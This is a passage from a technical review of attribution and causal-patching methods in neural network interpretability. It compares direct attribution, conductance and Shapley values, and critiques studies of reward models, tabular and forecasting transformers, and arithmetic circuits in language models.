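The sum is exact only if nothing comes between the stream and the final linear layer. Most transformers apply layer normalisation there, which divides the stream by a measure of its own size, so removing one component changes the scale of all the others. Analysts usually hold the scale at its recorded value. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measured the resulting error for the attention heads of GPT-2 small by subtracting each head's output from the final stream and recalculating the scale. On average, the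 effect calculated with a fixed scale differed from the recalculated effect by 49% of the latter's size. The difference was zero in a version of the model retrained to work without normalisation.

An error of this size doesn't necessarily change the ranking. On the task with years, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared neurons' contributions at the final layer with the results of patching their direct paths, and found that the two differed only in magnitude.

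Direct attribution can be preferable when a patch would remove the behaviour under study. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) looks for the heads that resolve a conflict between the examples in a language model's prompt. Other, earlier heads detect the conflict. Patching clean activations into these earlier heads removes the conflict, so they would get credit for resolving it. The patching score would correctly measure their effect, but it wouldn't identify the heads that resolve the conflict. Patching only the direct paths would also avoid this problem.

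### A test on reward models

Nadaf compared direct linear attribution with patching in two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, each with eight billion parameters and 32 layers. Using one pair of answers from each of three categories, Nadaf ranked the 64 attention and MLP outputs by the size of their direct attribution and again by the size of their noising effect. The table shows the correlations between the two rankings, where 1 means identical and −1 means reversed.

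| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

For Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the highest direct attributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 units of reward). The first two MLPs (30.31 and 11.53) and the first attention layer (6.09) had the largest patching effects, but the late MLPs had almost no effect when patched. For the correctness pair, attention in the middle layers had the largest patching effects.

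Nadaf concludes that direct attribution doesn't predict causal importance, and suggests that other pathways compensate for the loss of a late MLP but not for the loss of an early layer. This redundancy may contribute to the mismatch, but the linear chain produces a reversed ranking with no redundancy. An early component's patching score includes everything later layers do with its output, so early components will often rank higher by patching than by direct attribution.

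Redundancy also can't explain why the last MLP had almost no effect, because no later layer can compensate for it. Apart from the normalisation, replacing its output at the final token should change the reward by exactly its direct attribution, and McGrath and colleagues did find that the two measures agreed in the last layers.

A more likely explanation is that the two scores covered different token positions. Nadaf read the attributions at the final token, where a reward model computes its score. The patches replaced a component's output at each position with its output at the same position in the other text, up to the length of the shorter text. If the preferred answer is longer, the patch ends before the final token. For the last MLP, such a patch has no effect on the score, because no later attention layer can carry the change to the final token. If the preferred answer is shorter, its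 final token receives an activation from partway through the rejected answer.

In the first layer, by contrast, patching almost every position is nearly the same as swapping the text. The largest effect was 30.31, nearly five times the average reward gap of 6.4 between preferred and rejected helpfulness answers. The patched run may therefore have been an unnatural mixture of two texts rather than the preferred answer with one thing missing.

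Nadaf's attribution scores leave out the final normalisation, whose scale can differ between the two answers. If a component contributes 6 to each answer before normalisation, and normalisation divides by 2 for one answer and 3 for the other, its real contributions are 3 and 2. The difference is 1, but the library would report 0. ArmoRM combines 19 scores using weights that depend on the prompt, but the library approximates this with a plain average.

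The correlations come from only one pair per category. Three of the six have p-values below 0.05, but each p-value was calculated across the 64 components of one pair, so it doesn't measure whether the correlation holds for other pairs. The attribution ranking is better established, since the last MLP was among the top ten components for at least 192 of 200 pairs in each of these categories and both models. Patching one pair took about 30 minutes, and attribution took 10 seconds. A fairer test would patch only the final token, using the other answer's final token as the source, and repeat this for many pairs.

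### Dividing the change among neurons

Direct linear attribution accounts for the whole output because it decomposes only the last step. Other methods also assign scores that sum to the whole output, a property called *completeness*, but they credit earlier components for the effects their outputs have through later layers.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, introduced *conductance*, which extends integrated gradients to neurons inside a network. The input moves in a straight line from the contrast to the clean input as *α* goes from 0 to 1. The conductance of a neuron with activation *y* is

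∫₀¹ (∂*F*/∂*y*) (d*y*/d*α*) d*α*,

where *F* is the output. At each small step, the slope of the output with respect to the neuron is multiplied by how far the neuron has just moved, and the products are added up.

Suppose *h*₁ and *h*₂ both rise steadily from 0 to 1 in the network where either is enough. During the first half of the path, the slope for *h*₁ is 10 and *h*₁ rises by 0.5, which contributes 5. During the second half, the slope is 0. *h*₁ and *h*₂ therefore each have a conductance of 5, and together they account for the full change of 10.

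Dhamdhere and colleagues originally wrote conductance as a sum over all the input's features, which they found slow to compute. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) used the chain rule to prove that this sum equals the shorter formula above. The shorter formula gives the conductance of every neuron in a layer with one forward and one backward pass per step along the path.

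Conductance gives a score of zero to a neuron that never changes along the path or never affects the output. Its scores sum to the total change in output within each layer, but not across the network. In the chain, *h*₁ has a conductance of 3. In the next layer, *h*₂ has 2 and the copy of *h*₁ that bypasses it has 1. Adding the scores of *h*₁ and *h*₂ would count the effect through *h*₂ twice, as it does with noising.

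The scores also depend on how the activations change between the two inputs. If *h*₁ finishes rising before *h*₂ starts, *h*₁ gets all 10 and *h*₂ gets 0, even though the later layers and the activations at both inputs are unchanged. Patching would give the same results as before. The intermediate points are blends of the two inputs, and for text these blends don't correspond to any actual sentence.

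Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, proposed a related measure, *internal influence*, at about the same time. It is the average slope of the output with respect to a neuron over some distribution of inputs *P*:

∫ (∂*F*/∂*y*) *P*(*x*) d*x*.

One forward and one backward pass per input give the slopes for all the neurons in a layer. Leino and colleagues prove that no other measure satisfies a set of five axioms. One axiom requires a linear model's influences to equal its coefficients, and another requires the measure to depend only on the network's behaviour on inputs from the chosen distribution.

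Internal influence doesn't multiply the slope by the change in the neuron, so its scores don't add up to the total change in the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate their objection to this with a network that first computes −*x* and then passes the result on unchanged. As *x* goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The second neuron has an internal influence of +1 but a conductance of −1, and they consider the positive sign misleading.

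Leino and colleagues reply that influence measures sensitivity, not a share of the output, and they see no obvious reason why sensitivities should add up. Both numbers are correct here. Raising the neuron's activation by one unit would raise the output by 1, but on this input the activation fell, and so did the output.

### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, apply it to the parts of a network. Start with every component ablated, switch them on one at a time in a random order, and record how much the readout changes when each comes on. A component's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

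*φ*ᵢ = (1/*n*) Σ_S [*V*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *V*(*S*)] / C(*n* − 1, |*S*|).

*V*(*S*) is the readout when only the components in *S* are on. The sum covers every set *S* that excludes component *i*, and C(*n* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of such sets with the same size as *S*. As components are turned on in any one order, the changes in the readout add up to the difference between the full network's readout and the fully ablated network's, so the averages over all orders do too.

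Only one formula satisfies completeness and three other conditions. Those three are that a component that never changes the output scores zero, that two interchangeable components score the same, and that the scores for a sum of two readouts are the sums of the separate scores. The last condition lets an analyst add up the scores for 24 hourly forecasts to get the scores for the day's total.

Two activations can be added in only two orders. *h*₁ adds 10 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its value is 5, the average of its denoising and noising scores. This splits the interaction term equally between the two activations. With more components, the average also includes backgrounds in which only some of the others are on.

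The definition does not specify what it means for a component to be on. Ghorbani and Zou let the component compute its output from whatever input it receives. In the chain, this gives *h*₁ a value of 2 and *h*₂ a value of 1. If "on" instead means holding the stored clean activation, *h*₁ has a value of 1 and *h*₂ a value of 2, which also sum to 3.

Computing Shapley values exactly requires running the model once for every subset of components, which is more than a million runs for 20 components. Ghorbani and Zou instead estimated the values by sampling random orders of the components. On a network with 2,976 filters (groups of neurons that apply the same weights across an image), plain sampling needed around 100,000 samples per filter. Concentrating on filters that might belong in the top 100 reduced this to under 10,000 for most filters.

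Skipping subsets so small that the network's accuracy had already collapsed saved about as much again. A predicted price has no comparable lower limit, so this shortcut may not work for regression. In a larger image classifier with 17,216 filters, removing the 10 with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

Exact values are practical to compute for a few large parts. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides an attention head's effect among its queries, keys and values, which requires only eight combinations of clean and contrast activations. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) estimated values for the 256 "experts", or large blocks of neurons, that the language model Mixtral switches between.

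Researchers used Shapley values to rank a model's experts by their contribution to simple arithmetic, then removed some while the model solved school maths problems. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts reduced accuracy by 14%, roughly as much as removing a single high-ranked one. Removing only the lowest-ranked expert slightly improved accuracy, but removing the lowest five reduced it by 4%. Shapley values can therefore identify the important parts of a model without predicting the effect of each small removal.

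### Six scores for one activation

The table gives the scores for *h*₁ in the two toy networks, one where either activation is enough and one where both are needed. Both activations rise together from 0 to 1, and the total effect is 10 in each network.

| Method | Either is enough | Both are needed | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | 0 | 10 | The fall in the clean output when *h*₁ takes its contrast value |
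| Denoising | 10 | 0 | The rise in the contrast output when *h*₁ takes its clean value |
| Direct linear attribution | 10 | 0 | The change through the final layer alone, with all other components fixed |
| Joint-path integrated gradients (here equal to conductance) | 5 | 5 | The share of the change that passes through *h*₁ as both activations rise |
| Internal influence | 5 | 5 | The average slope with respect to *h*₁ along the same path |
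| Shapley value | 5 | 5 | The average change from switching *h*₁ on, over both orders |

These numbers are all correct, but they can't be used interchangeably as predictions. Overwriting *h*₁ with its contrast value in the clean run of the first network should not change the output. The direct attribution of 10 would predict the change correctly only if *m* were held fixed. Switching *h*₁ between 0 and 1 changes the output by either 0 or 10, depending on *h*₂, so a score of 5 matches neither change.

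A probe trained on *h*₁ would score perfectly in both networks, but it makes no causal claim.

The three methods that give 5 can't distinguish the two networks, although raising *h*₁ slightly above 1 in the clean run has no effect in the first network and adds 10 per unit in the second. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this is a general problem for methods that are complete and treat each additive part of a model separately, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular Shapley method. Unless users know more about the model, they may do no better than guessing when they use such scores to decide whether the output rises with a feature, or responds to it at all.

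The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues are about a network's inputs and allow for the worst case among many possible models. However, a hidden layer is the input to the rest of the network, so the same concern applies to conductance when the later layers are flexible enough. They recommend choosing a specific question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. Patching does this for one replacement value at a time.

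Experiments on image classifiers also suggest that completeness helps little in predicting the effect of removing one part. For each of 100 images, Dhamdhere and colleagues took the ten filters that a method scored highest, removed them one at a time, and compared the effects with the scores. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance and 0.49 for internal influence, but 0.92 for the gradient multiplied by the activation, which isn't complete. The three figures are only roughly comparable because each method had its own ten filters. Dhamdhere and colleagues regard the 0.92 as an artefact, because removing a single filter resembles taking a gradient, but that resemblance is an advantage for someone who plans to remove a single filter.

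Shrikumar and colleagues removed a tenth of a layer's neurons at once from a network that classifies handwritten digits. Conductance predicted the change in output no better than the gradient multiplied by the change in activation, and took about 40 times as long. In the second layer, the two methods had average errors of 255.5 and 255.3 respectively, compared with 145.7 for DeepLIFT, another complete method, which uses finite changes instead of gradients. The researchers warn against generalising from the similar errors of the first two methods, because gradients fail badly when a neuron is saturated.

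*Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay et al., 2019) argues that causal effects shouldn't have to sum to the change in output. Its example is the function *y* = *ab*, starting from *a* = *b* = 2. When the inputs change to *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, integrated gradients gives *a* a score of 3.5. When they change to *a* = 3 and *b* = 100, the score is 51, although *a* has changed by the same amount.

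This difference also has sources other than completeness. Noising *a* lowers the output by 5 in the first case and by 100 in the second, because the effect of *a* depends on *b*. Only denoising gives 2 in both cases, since it holds *b* at its original value. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prefer to average over many values of the other inputs. The resulting score for *a* is stable but no longer explains either particular output.

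### Choosing a method

Suppose a model forecasts electricity demand of 900 megawatts for Tuesday and 600 for Monday, and an operator has to explain the extra 300. Noising scores could sum to 0 or to 600. An additive method assigns all 300 megawatts to parts of the model, so the operator can see how much of the rise the listed parts account for. Direct linear attribution is complete, so if the scores and the constant don't add up to the prediction, the program has a bug or has mishandled the normalisation.

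Shapley values over a few meaningful groups are a good choice for a complete account of one prediction, because they include effects through later layers and don't depend on a path of blended inputs. The groups could be the parts of the network that process weather, calendar and past demand, if it has such parts. Direct linear attribution is better for finding which components contribute directly to the final number, or for scanning thousands of predictions for unusual ones. It can't show where a mistake began if later layers passed it on.

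Patching is the better choice when someone intends to act on the result. To find out whether disabling a suspicious head would lower Tuesday's forecast, the operator can measure the effect of exactly that intervention on Tuesday's input. If a repair changes several heads, the operator should patch them together. A patching score is also easier to refute than a Shapley value. Anyone with the model can repeat the patching run and compare the two forecasts, but repeating one run can't refute a Shapley value because it is an average over many partly ablated networks.

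## What has been found in models that predict numbers?

Researchers have used causal mediation analysis to study arithmetic in language models since 2023. Comparable work on models that output a number directly is newer. Apart from the reward models in the previous section, it covers one model for tables and several for forecasting.

### A model for tables

Each of the 18 layers of TabPFN-2.5 has one attention module that moves information between the rows of a table and another that moves it between the features within a row. Gupta and colleagues studied the second type of module, which has three heads per layer, on their two artificial tasks, predicting *y* = *ab* + *c* and predicting the square of the sum of 50 features.

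One study first ran the model on a contrast input, replaced the entire residual stream after one layer with its clean value, and recovered about 100% of the clean prediction. This happened at every layer because the later layers receive only that stream. Once it has its clean value, they must compute the clean prediction, regardless of where the relevant information is normally processed. The result therefore doesn't show that this information is widely distributed, although the study took it as a sign of that. A figure far below 100% would only have revealed a bug. Patching can locate the relevant information only if it leaves part of the state unchanged, such as other heads or tokens.

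The table shows the largest effect for each head number, with its layer in brackets, counting from zero. The last column is a percentage of the gap between the clean and contrast predictions, and the other columns are in standard deviations.

| Head | *ab* + *c*, ablation | *ab* + *c*, patching | Squared sum, ablation | Squared sum, patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 (13) | 0.228 (13) | 0.023 (15) | +13.2% (5) |
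| 1 | 0.016 (12) | 0.196 (12) | 0.035 (17) | −25.5% (17) |
| 2 | 0.076 (0) | 0.228 (6) | 0.074 (16) | −18.5% (13) |

In a city where house prices have a standard deviation of €100,000, the largest ablation effect would be €7,600. Gupta and colleagues describe head 2 as a dominant head whose peak moves from layer 0 to layer 16 when the task changes. However, each layer has its own three heads with their own weights, numbered arbitrarily, so head 2 in layer 0 and head 2 in layer 16 are different components. The layer 0 head mattered about equally on both tasks, with an effect of 0.066 on the second, while the layer 16 head mattered only on the second.

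Patching ranks the heads differently from ablation. On the first task, one head stands out under ablation, but under patching the best head of each number, taken across layers, has a similar score. Head 2 also has its largest ablation effect in layer 0 but its largest patching effect in layer 6. The two methods can disagree because they measure different quantities.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the percentages are negative because the clean and contrast runs have diverged so far by the later layers that inserting a clean activation disrupts the contrast run. The contrast was extreme, since adding 3 to each of ten of the features raises their sum by 30, more than four times its standard deviation of about 7. A head that normally opposes the rest of the network could also score negative, as the negative name movers do in GPT-2. Noising the same heads would help distinguish the two explanations.

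They also patched the module's output at one token at a time. On the first task, they report that the token for *b*, the feature they had altered, restored more than 100% of the gap in the early layers, and the token for *a* about 55%. By the last layer, the label token, from which the model reads its prediction, restored about 100%. The token for *c* had almost no effect, and ablating it changed the prediction by only 1%. This is odd because *c* accounts for half the variance of the target, and the tokens may be misnamed. According to the paper's appendix, the software expands three features to seven and packs them three to a token, so the tokens can't correspond one to one to *a*, *b* and *c*. If the supposed *c* token holds only the last of the seven, an artificial "fingerprint" feature, that would explain its tiny effect.

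### Features inside Chronos

Chronos is a forecasting transformer that sorts the values of a time series into 4,096 bins and predicts the bins that come next. *Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) looked for mediators smaller than a layer but more meaningful than a neuron, using a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large collection. The collection had 8,192 features per layer, and each vector of 1,024 numbers could use 64 of them.

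To ablate a feature, Mishra set it to zero, rebuilt the activation from the remaining features, and inserted the result into the forward pass. Mishra then measured how much this raised CRPS, an error measure for forecasts given as probability distributions, on electricity transformer data. The table covers 64 features in each of three encoder layers.

| Encoder layer | Median rise, one feature removed | Largest rise, one feature removed | CRPS as 64 features are removed cumulatively |
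|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 7.05 to 21.54 |
| 11 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 2.61 to 25.32 |
| 23 (final) | 2.98 | 11.65 | 3.62 to 2.73 |

A larger experiment removed 200 features from the final layer. All 392 ablations made the forecasts worse, and Mishra concludes that the model uses every feature tested. A simpler explanation for many of these results is that rebuilding a vector from 64 features loses some information even when no feature is removed. Each ablation is compared with the untouched model, so every score includes the error from rebuilding.

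In the larger experiment, the error from rebuilding the activation seems to account for nearly all of each feature's score. Removing a single feature raised the CRPS by 2.37 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 across the 200 features and a maximum of 2.44. Removing the features cumulatively left the CRPS almost unchanged, at 3.58 instead of 3.59. If each feature really contributed 2.37, removing 200 should have raised the CRPS far more than removing one. A better baseline would be the forecast from the rebuilt activation with every feature still in place.

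This also affects the most surprising result, that removing 64 features from the final layer improved the forecasts. Mishra suggests that these features help with other kinds of series but hurt on this dataset. If rebuilding adds about 2.4 to the error, however, the starting CRPS of 3.59 already includes that increase, and the original Chronos would have a CRPS of about 1.2. The improved CRPS of 2.73 would then still be worse than the original model's.

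Error from rebuilding the activations can't explain the rise of 38.61 in layer 11, since half the features there had effects of 1.26 or less. At least one direction in the middle of the encoder seems to have a large influence on accuracy, but its effect doesn't combine simply with the effects of the others. Mishra selected features for both experiments by the same criterion, so the group of 64 presumably includes this feature, yet removing the whole group gave a CRPS of only 25.32. Either removing the other features undid some of the damage, or the estimates, which used four sampled forecasts per series, are noisy.

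Mishra concludes that the middle layer detects abrupt changes and that the forecasts rely on this. The evidence is that 1,024 of the layer's features correlate with upward jumps in artificial series, but this doesn't establish that the few features with large effects are among them.

### Removing a component or training without it

An ablation score can also be large because the rest of the network has adapted to the component. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, tested this by comparing ablation with retraining. They asked whether attention or the MLPs build properties such as a segment's volatility. They mainly studied PatchTST, a forecasting model whose tokens each hold 16 successive time steps, on eight datasets.

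Probes suggested that the MLPs contributed more than attention. In the first layer, attention raised the accuracy of the probes by 6.4 percentage points on average, and the MLP by another 20.4. Kim and Kim then patched the same components. They made the contrast input by shuffling the 16-step chunks of the original series, and measured how much restoring a clean activation reduced the forecast's mean squared error. Restoring attention reduced the error by at most 0.022 on the four datasets where the probes had found almost no contribution from attention, and by 0.036 to 0.229 on the other four.

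Restoring the MLP removed more of the error than restoring attention did on seven of the eight datasets. Kim and Kim point out that this comparison favours the MLP, because its clean output already reflects the clean output of attention. They therefore draw conclusions only from attention's scores.

Next, they removed attention from every layer of the trained model, which raised the average error by 14.4%. But when they trained the model without attention from the start, its error was only 2.0% higher than the full model's, and at most 5.4% higher on any dataset. The later layers of the first model had learned to use attention's output and were not retrained after it was removed. The 14.4% figure is therefore useful for predicting the effect of switching attention off in that particular network, but not for judging whether forecasting needs attention.

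The relative importance of attention and MLPs also varies with the architecture. Removing the MLPs raised the error by 35.1% in PatchTST but by 14.0% in iTransformer, where each token holds the whole history of one variable. On average, removing attention from PatchTST did 0.45 times as much damage as removing its MLPs, compared with 1.32 times as much in iTransformer.

### Transplanting a market crash

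Sanyal, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *time2time*, asked whether forecasting models contain something like a concept of a market crash. They used Chronos and another model, Toto, with 128-day stretches of the NASDAQ-100 share index. Instead of copying an activation from one run to another, they copied its mean and standard deviation over time. If *A* is an activation from a calm period, they replaced it with

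*Ã* = *σ*(crash) × (*A* − *μ*(calm)) / *σ*(calm) + *μ*(crash),

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of that activation in each period. The patched activation keeps the calm period's pattern over time but has the crash's average level and spread.

When Sanyal and colleagues inserted crash statistics at layer 8, both models forecast a sharp fall after a calm period. Inserting calm statistics had the opposite effect on forecasts after a crash. They present these results mostly as plots of individual forecasts, so there is no average effect to compare with other studies. They also created artificial crashes of increasing severity, and the more severe ones produced steeper forecast declines.

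These experiments show that the mean and spread of the activations can control the forecast. They are weaker evidence that the model has a concept of a crash. The artificial crashes changed the slope, the volatility and the sudden jumps together, so a model that tracked only the slope could produce the same ordering. Transplanting the statistics of an ordinary falling series with the same slope and volatility would be a useful control.

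The comparison of historical crashes has a similar problem. Statistics from 2000 led to steeper falls than those from 2008, while statistics from 2020 led to milder ones, which the researchers interpret as a scale of severity. But their 2020 window runs from 30 January to 6 June, by which time the index had regained its losses. Statistics averaged over the whole window would therefore lead to a milder fall even if the model did not represent the crash's severity.

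*Ã* is also a mixture that may not match the activation for any real series, so the resulting change isn't an indirect effect between two inputs. Even a successful edit of this kind may prove little. Yang and colleagues found edits that worked in all 63 combinations of model and property, but the median cosine similarity between these edits and the changes produced by changing the input was only 0.028.

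As a control, Yang and colleagues calculated edits towards responses that belonged to other inputs. These edits usually fitted into an equally small set of directions, so being easy to steer appears to be a general property of the networks rather than evidence of a particular concept. They also report that 99.6% of the squared length of the natural changes lay in directions with no first-order effect on the forecast. Almost any change would lie mostly in such directions, because the state has thousands of dimensions and a forecast of 16 numbers can respond to at most 16 independent directions.

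### Tracing a sum through a language model

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) were the first to apply mediation analysis to arithmetic, in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. They asked GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, questions such as "What is the product of 11 and 17?" and repeated the main tests on three other models.

Like most later researchers, they used numbers that the model writes as a single token. With multi-token answers, the analysis would mix the calculation with writing out the digits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) confines its arithmetic experiments to a Llama model because the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B split most two- and three-digit numbers into several tokens.

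Stolfo and colleagues ran two questions that differed only in their operands, the numbers to be combined. They denoised the second run by patching in, one at a time, the first run's output of every attention module and MLP at every token. If *r* is the answer to the first question and *r*′ the answer to the second, the score is

½ × [(*P*\*(*r*) − *P*(*r*)) / *P*(*r*) + (*P*(*r*′) − *P*\*(*r*′)) / *P*\*(*r*′)],

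where *P* is a probability before the patch and *P*\* the same probability after it. Suppose a patch raises the probability of *r* from 1% to 3% and lowers that of *r*′ from 60% to 40%. The score is ½ × (2 + 0.5) = 1.25. If the probability of *r* had risen from 0.01% to 2.01%, also by two percentage points, the score would have been about 100. Very small starting probabilities can therefore dominate an average, although the researchers reached the same conclusions with differences in log-probabilities. The score also ignores whether a wrong answer is close to the right one.

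The components that stood out in GPT-J were the first MLP at the operand tokens and, at the last token, the attention modules in layers 11–18 and the MLPs around layer 20. Changing the operator instead of the operands, for example from a sum to a product, gave a similar pattern that began at the operator's token. Stolfo and colleagues proposed that early layers process the numbers and the operator, attention carries this information to the end of the question, and the late MLPs turn it into the result.

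To test the last step, the researchers compared questions with different operands but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. If the late MLPs carry the result, patching them between these questions should change little. They measured the share of the total MLP effect that came from MLPs in the second half of the network at the last token, calculating effects by summing log(1 + score). They also tried a task that required looking up a number in the prompt and another that required recalling a fact.

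| Difference between the two prompts | Share of the late MLPs in GPT-J |
|---|---|
| Operands and result | 40.2% |
| Operands only | 4.4% |
| Numbers to look up | 8.7% |
| Subject of a factual question | 4.2% |

In the three other models, the share also fell when the result stayed fixed, from 33.5–43.2% to 5.8–7.5%. However, if this control used the same formula, part of the drop may be an artefact. When *r* and *r*′ are the same number, the two terms of the score largely cancel and leave (*P*\* − *P*)² / (2*PP*\*). A fall in the answer's probability from 50% to 40% then scores only 0.025, while in the main experiment the same fall in the probability of *r*′ adds 0.125 to the score. This distorts the shares because small effects shrink more than large ones.

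The position of the peak is better evidence, because this formula shouldn't change which layer has the largest effect. When the result stayed fixed, the MLP peak moved from layers 19–20 to layers 14–18, while attention still peaked around layer 13. This fits the proposal that attention carries the operands and the later MLPs carry the result.

A comparison of individual neurons also suggests that the late MLPs do more than handle numbers in general. The researchers ranked the 4,096 output dimensions of the layer 19 MLP by their effects on each task and compared the top 400. Arithmetic with digits and arithmetic with number words shared 50% of them. Arithmetic and number look-up shared only 22–23%, and arithmetic and factual recall shared 9–10%, as expected by chance.

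### What do the late layers compute?

Stolfo and colleagues located the calculation but did not explain how it works. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) applied the same score to individual neurons, mainly in Llama3-8B. The researchers kept about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) in the later MLPs and replaced the others with their averages. The model retained most of its performance.

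Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. For example, one is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to an even operand or to a pattern of digits. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each add a little to the logit of 158, and together they make it the answer with the highest logit. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule of this kind and called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

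The researchers tested the idea by switching off all the neurons that followed one rule. Accuracy on the sums covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, more than it fell on other sums. It didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still supported the right answer. More of these neurons applied to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right, although the researchers had expected mistakes to occur where too few rules applied. The neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly smaller on the sums the model got wrong.

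Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a more unified account. They found that GPT-J and two other models represent a number *a* approximately as a combination of *a* itself and the pairs

cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each pair gives the position of a hand on a dial with *T* marks, and the term *a* gives the overall size. Adding 7 and 5 on the dial with ten marks turns the hand by 252° and then by 180°, for a total of 432°. This is one full turn plus 72°, so the hand points to 2, the last digit of 12.

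To test whether the model uses this representation, they patched in the closest fitted combination instead of the stored activation. Patching in the original activation at the best layer raised the logit of the correct sum by 8.34. The fitted version, which has only nine terms, raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a generic nine-dimensional summary of the activations and 3.09 for a polynomial fit. The fitted version did worse than the generic summary on three other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5, so the representation is probably incomplete.

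In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9–14 bring the two numbers to the last token, MLPs in layers 14–18 form the representation of the sum, and later MLPs convert it to logits. This broadly agrees with the route Stolfo and colleagues found. Patching 20 of the 448 heads together had 83.9% of the effect of patching all 448.

The heuristics and the periodic features may partly describe the same thing at different scales. A neuron that responds to even numbers depends on a feature with period two, and one that responds to a range of values depends on the number's overall size. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* describes a similar split, in which MLPs mainly approximate the size of the answer and attention mainly computes properties such as whether it is even. Nikankin and colleagues consider periodic features only part of the mechanism.

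*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how a language model adds numbers. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* summarises the finding as two pathways, one for coarse and one for fine-grained processing of numbers. For 36 + 59, knowing that the total is in the nineties and ends in 5 is enough to give 95. Each pathway would have only part of the answer, so patching one could produce a wrong number that is close to the right one, or one that is far off but has the right last digit.

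### Where the answer appears

*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) located the transfer to the last token precisely. Yan patched the residual stream of Llama-3-8B between pairs of three-digit additions, replacing either the last token's vector or the vectors of all the other tokens. Up to layer 16, replacing the last token's vector never made the model write the other sum's answer, while replacing the other tokens' vectors did so about 99% of the time. From layer 17 onwards, the model always wrote the other sum's answer when the last token's vector was replaced, and almost never when the other vectors were.

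Unlike the whole-layer patches in TabPFN, these tests left part of the stream unchanged, so the result wasn't guaranteed. In an ablation that confirmed it, switching off attention from layer 17 onwards reduced accuracy to about zero, but switching it off from layer 18 onwards left at least 99.9% of the answers correct. Attention in layer 17 therefore seems to complete the transfer of information from the other tokens to the last one.

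*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* compares arithmetic written as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. On multiplications with answers below 1,000, Llama-3-8B's accuracy was 75.4% with symbols, 96.9% with code and 65.3% with word problems. The researchers used attribution patching to find candidate neurons and exact patching to rank them, and identified neurons that were important in all three formats.

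They then took problems that the model had solved in one format but failed in another, and copied these neurons' activations from the first format to the second. Doing this for about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication. Doing it for the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. The researchers conclude that the failures come from wrong activations in a mechanism that the formats share, not from separate mechanisms for each format.

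But the copied neurons were in layers 16 and above, at the last token, where Yan found the finished answer. The patch may have supplied the answer without repairing the calculation. Either way, the later layers can use activations from one format during a run on another, so the formats must share some way of encoding the result. Copying activations from a run with different numbers can separate the two explanations, because a patch that carries a finished answer should make the model output the answer to the other problem.

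### Small effects and large ones

Most of the effects on continuous outputs are small. The largest ablation effect of any TabPFN head was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and on half the datasets, restoring PatchTST's entire first attention module reduced the squared error by no more than 0.022. Scores in the arithmetic studies can look far larger, but this doesn't mean the components of those models matter more.

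Much of the difference comes from the readout, because a modest change in a logit can change a probability by a large factor. Adding 2 to the logit of an answer with a probability of 10% raises that probability to about 45%, which makes the first fraction in Stolfo and colleagues' score 3.5. A small shift can also change which number a language model writes, whereas it moves a forecast only slightly. Individual neurons in the arithmetic studies usually contribute little too, so Nikankin and colleagues needed hundreds of them in each layer.

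The expected effect of a patch is also easier to specify for arithmetic than for forecasts. Every arithmetic prompt has an exact answer, so researchers can check whether a patch produces a specific number. For example, Yan counted changing the tens digit of 423 from 2 to 5 as a success only if the model wrote 453. For a forecast, a researcher needs artificial series with a known law, like those of Yang and colleagues, to calculate how far each future value should move, because error measures such as CRPS don't provide this.

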